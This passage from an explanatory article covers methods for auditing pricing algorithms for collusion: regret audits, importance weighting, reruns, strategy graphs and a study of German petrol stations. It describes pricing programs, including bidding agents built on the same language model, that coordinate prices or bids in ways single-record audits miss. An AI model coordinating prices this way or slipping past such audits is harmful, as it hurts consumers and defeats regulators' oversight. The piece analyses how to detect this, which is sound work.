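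Seller A passes the regret audit, so a pass doesn't show that the seller's market is competitive. Seller B fails badly. With A at 9.99, B would have sold in every period at 9.98, so its regret is 9.98 − 2.45 = 7.53. But B couldn't have earned that much for long, because A's program would learn to undercut a constant price of 9.98, and the price would fall. B's calibrated regret is large even though its policy is profitable once A's response is taken into account.

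Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would catch B, and that prices can't stay high if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret. Both points are right, but the audit then works as a rule for every seller in the market rather than a test of one suspect. Roth and Hartline still disagree, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reports. Roth points out that a seller can have regret by being "kind of dumb", and adds: "Historically, that hasn't been illegal." Hartline would ban every pricing program that doesn't eliminate calibrated regret. He doesn't regard the case of A and B as collusion, because "Collusion is a two-way thing" and each seller must be able to avoid it on its own.

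A legislature could reasonably adopt Hartline's rule, since programs that satisfy it exist. But an authority that wants to prove the bookseller colluded in March can't rely on a failed audit, because B would fail without having made any agreement or threat.

Some legislators have instead tried to stop programs from exchanging information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that recent laws in California and New York could forbid programs that compete properly. They prove that in some games, a program without calibrated regret inevitably picks up valuable information from the pattern of play when it faces any of a broad class of learning opponents. Information is valuable here if it lets a player earn more than any single fixed action would. They constructed these games for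 the proof, so two booksellers might still be able to learn to compete without such an exchange.

### Bids that move together

Sellers could also coordinate in a way that doesn't show in any one seller's record. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each draw a bid uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If they draw independently, the winning bid averages 2/3. If they always draw the same number, it averages 1/2. Each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases, so a test that examines one record at a time is no more likely to flag the coordinated pair than the independent pair.

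A regret audit also relies on one record. Coordinated bidders have some calibrated regret, but in the cases Xu and colleagues checked, honest bidders whose bids vary for reasons the auditor can't explain have at least as much. An audit lenient enough to pass these honest bidders would also pass the coordinated ones. Xu and colleagues proved only part of this and left the general claim as a conjecture.

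Companies might coordinate like this by accident if they used the same language model. The researchers gave 20 models three different prompts each and had them bid. After accounting for everything the auditor could observe, bids by two agents built on the same model had a correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for different models. This effect is small. In simulated data, comparing the two bidders' records would reveal a strong correlation. But in 24 days of real auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, bidders the researchers treated as honest were already so correlated that a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate could flag only correlations above thresholds of 0.50 to 0.81.

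### Reweighting longer sequences

Dividing sales by the probability of a price is the simplest form of importance weighting. The same idea can estimate what a different policy would have earned over several periods. For each recorded sequence, the auditor computes a weight:

W = (new₁/old₁) × (new₂/old₂) × … × (newₙ/oldₙ)

In each fraction, "old" is the probability the program gave to the price it posted, and "new" is the probability the alternative policy would have given to the same price after the same history. The estimate is the average of W × profit over all sequences. Sequences that the alternative policy would have produced more often count for more.

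Suppose the program charges 9 on one day in ten, and the auditor wants to know what the shop would have earned by charging 9 for five days in a row. Each day at 9 multiplies the sequence's weight by 1/0.1 = 10, so five such days give a weight of 10⁵ = 100,000. Every other sequence has a weight of zero. If the days are independent, only one five-day sequence in 100,000 has a price of 9 on all five days, and the shop would need about 1,370 years of daily prices to expect one.

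With 1,000 recorded sequences, the estimate will almost certainly be zero. If one sequence qualifies and earned 450, the estimate jumps to 100,000 × 450/1,000 = 45,000. These errors would average out over endless sets of records, but the authority has only one. The effect of a modest policy change is much easier to estimate. If the alternative policy charges 9 on two days in ten instead of one, the largest possible weight for five days is 2⁵ = 32.

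If the program never charged 9, the formula would divide by zero and we couldn't get an estimate from the records. This lack of variation is common with language-model agents, which may do the same thing every time at one step and vary a lot at the next. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, studied agents that search for the files relevant to a software problem. They restarted the agents at selected steps to see whether the next action varied. If it varied, they estimated the step's effect from the agent's own choices. If not, they substituted another action and actually ran it.

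He and colleagues also explain when logged choices are as good as a randomised experiment. The log must contain everything the agent saw, so that choices made from the same logged information differ only because of the agent's random draw. An agent that summarises its earlier messages to save space can break this condition, and so can a manager who sometimes overrides the bookseller's program. He and colleagues met the condition and had 1,901 continuations, but none of the 190 step effects they estimated was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. An auditor whose log meets the condition may therefore still have far too little data to detect an effect.

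### When the rival would have responded

Weighting can't supply a response that never occurred in the data. Suppose the other bookseller checks prices once a week and doesn't respond to a cut that ends before it looks. The log contains many single days at 9, each with 30 copies sold and a profit of 90. If the shop moved to 9 permanently, the other seller would follow within a week. Sales might then settle at 22 copies a day, for a profit of 3 × 22 = 66, less than the 80 the shop earns at 10. An auditor who extrapolated from the single days would conclude that the shop was giving up 10 a day by not cutting its price permanently, when that cut would have cost it 14 a day.

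If the log contained enough long runs at 9, the weights would correctly account for the rival's reaction, because the recorded profits would include it. But those sequences have enormous weights. The problem is worse if the rival is learning, because it may respond differently to a cut in March than to the same cut in January.

Hartline and colleagues deliberately leave such reactions out of their audit. Another measure they discuss, policy regret, compares a seller's earnings with what it would have earned under a different policy after its rivals had responded. A seller that keeps its price at 10 to avoid provoking its rival can have zero policy regret, which is why they regard programs that minimise policy regret as a problem. A shop can therefore have a regret of 10 in their audit even if it would have lost money by permanently cutting its price.

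### The German petrol stations

A natural experiment compares markets affected by an outside event with markets that weren't. German petrol stations were well suited to this method because they must report their price changes to a public database, and pricing software that learns from data became widely available to them around 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise their study with Stephanie Assad and Lei Xu in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

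The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how fast it responded to competitors
- how strongly it responded to crude oil prices
- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each measure, they found the week with the clearest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, which fits when suppliers were advertising the software.

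Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when its local market was already changing. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of whether the brand's head office was encouraging adoption. This share is an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects whether a station adopts but shouldn't affect the station's margin in any other way.

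Suppose 60 per cent of one brand's stations adopt, compared with 10 per cent of another's, and average margins rise by 0.6 cents a litre more at the first brand. The difference in adoption is 50 percentage points, so the estimated effect of adopting is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 cents a litre. That is 15 per cent of an 8-cent margin, about what the study found. The estimate would be wrong if the brands that encouraged adoption also changed something else that raised margins, such as their loyalty schemes.

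Adoption raised margins much more where stations had competitors. Better forecasts of demand could explain higher margins, but they would also benefit a station with no local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent when all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. Where every station adopted, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

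This is strong evidence that adoption weakened competition in these markets, but weaker evidence of punishment, since a competitive seller also has reason to match a price cut. The researchers didn't know whether neighbouring stations used the same software, in which case a common supplier could have coordinated their prices, and they say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any particular company. An authority couldn't use an average over thousands of stations to show what one station's program would have done on a given day.

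### Matching the method to the claim

| Method | What the auditor needs | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated-regret audit | One seller's prices, their probabilities, sales, and a range of costs | The seller could, or couldn't, have earned more against the prices its rivals charged |
| Importance weighting | Logged probabilities, and actions the agent sometimes took | What the seller would have earned on average by taking those actions more or less often |
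| Natural experiment | Many markets, only some of which an outside event affected | The software raised prices or margins on average |
| Rerun | The restored agent, and for longer tests its rivals and market | How this agent responds to a situation, including one that never arose |

If nobody triggered a punishment in the field, only the rerun can produce it. None of these methods can show what would have happened in a particular episode without further assumptions about chance.

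Another method needs the frozen policies but no simulated customers. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) query both sellers' policies in every state and draw an arrow from each state to the one that follows it. The profit-based collusion index rose and fell with the number of arrows leading into the state where prices settle, and with how often the shortest routes between other states pass through a single state. These features could help an authority that doesn't know the sellers' costs or demand well enough to compute the index. But the researchers judged the features by how well they tracked high profits, so the correlation doesn't show that the policies deter price cuts.

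If an audit shows that the bookseller gave up profit by charging 10, a rerun can help explain why. The shop's random prices can also show whether the rerun is faulty. Suppose the simulated rival follows 70 per cent of one-day cuts by the next day, but the real rival followed only 22 of the 100 random one-day cuts in the log. Weak demand can't explain the difference, because the shop's program didn't choose the days of those cuts. The auditor should discard the simulated rival and any price war it produced.
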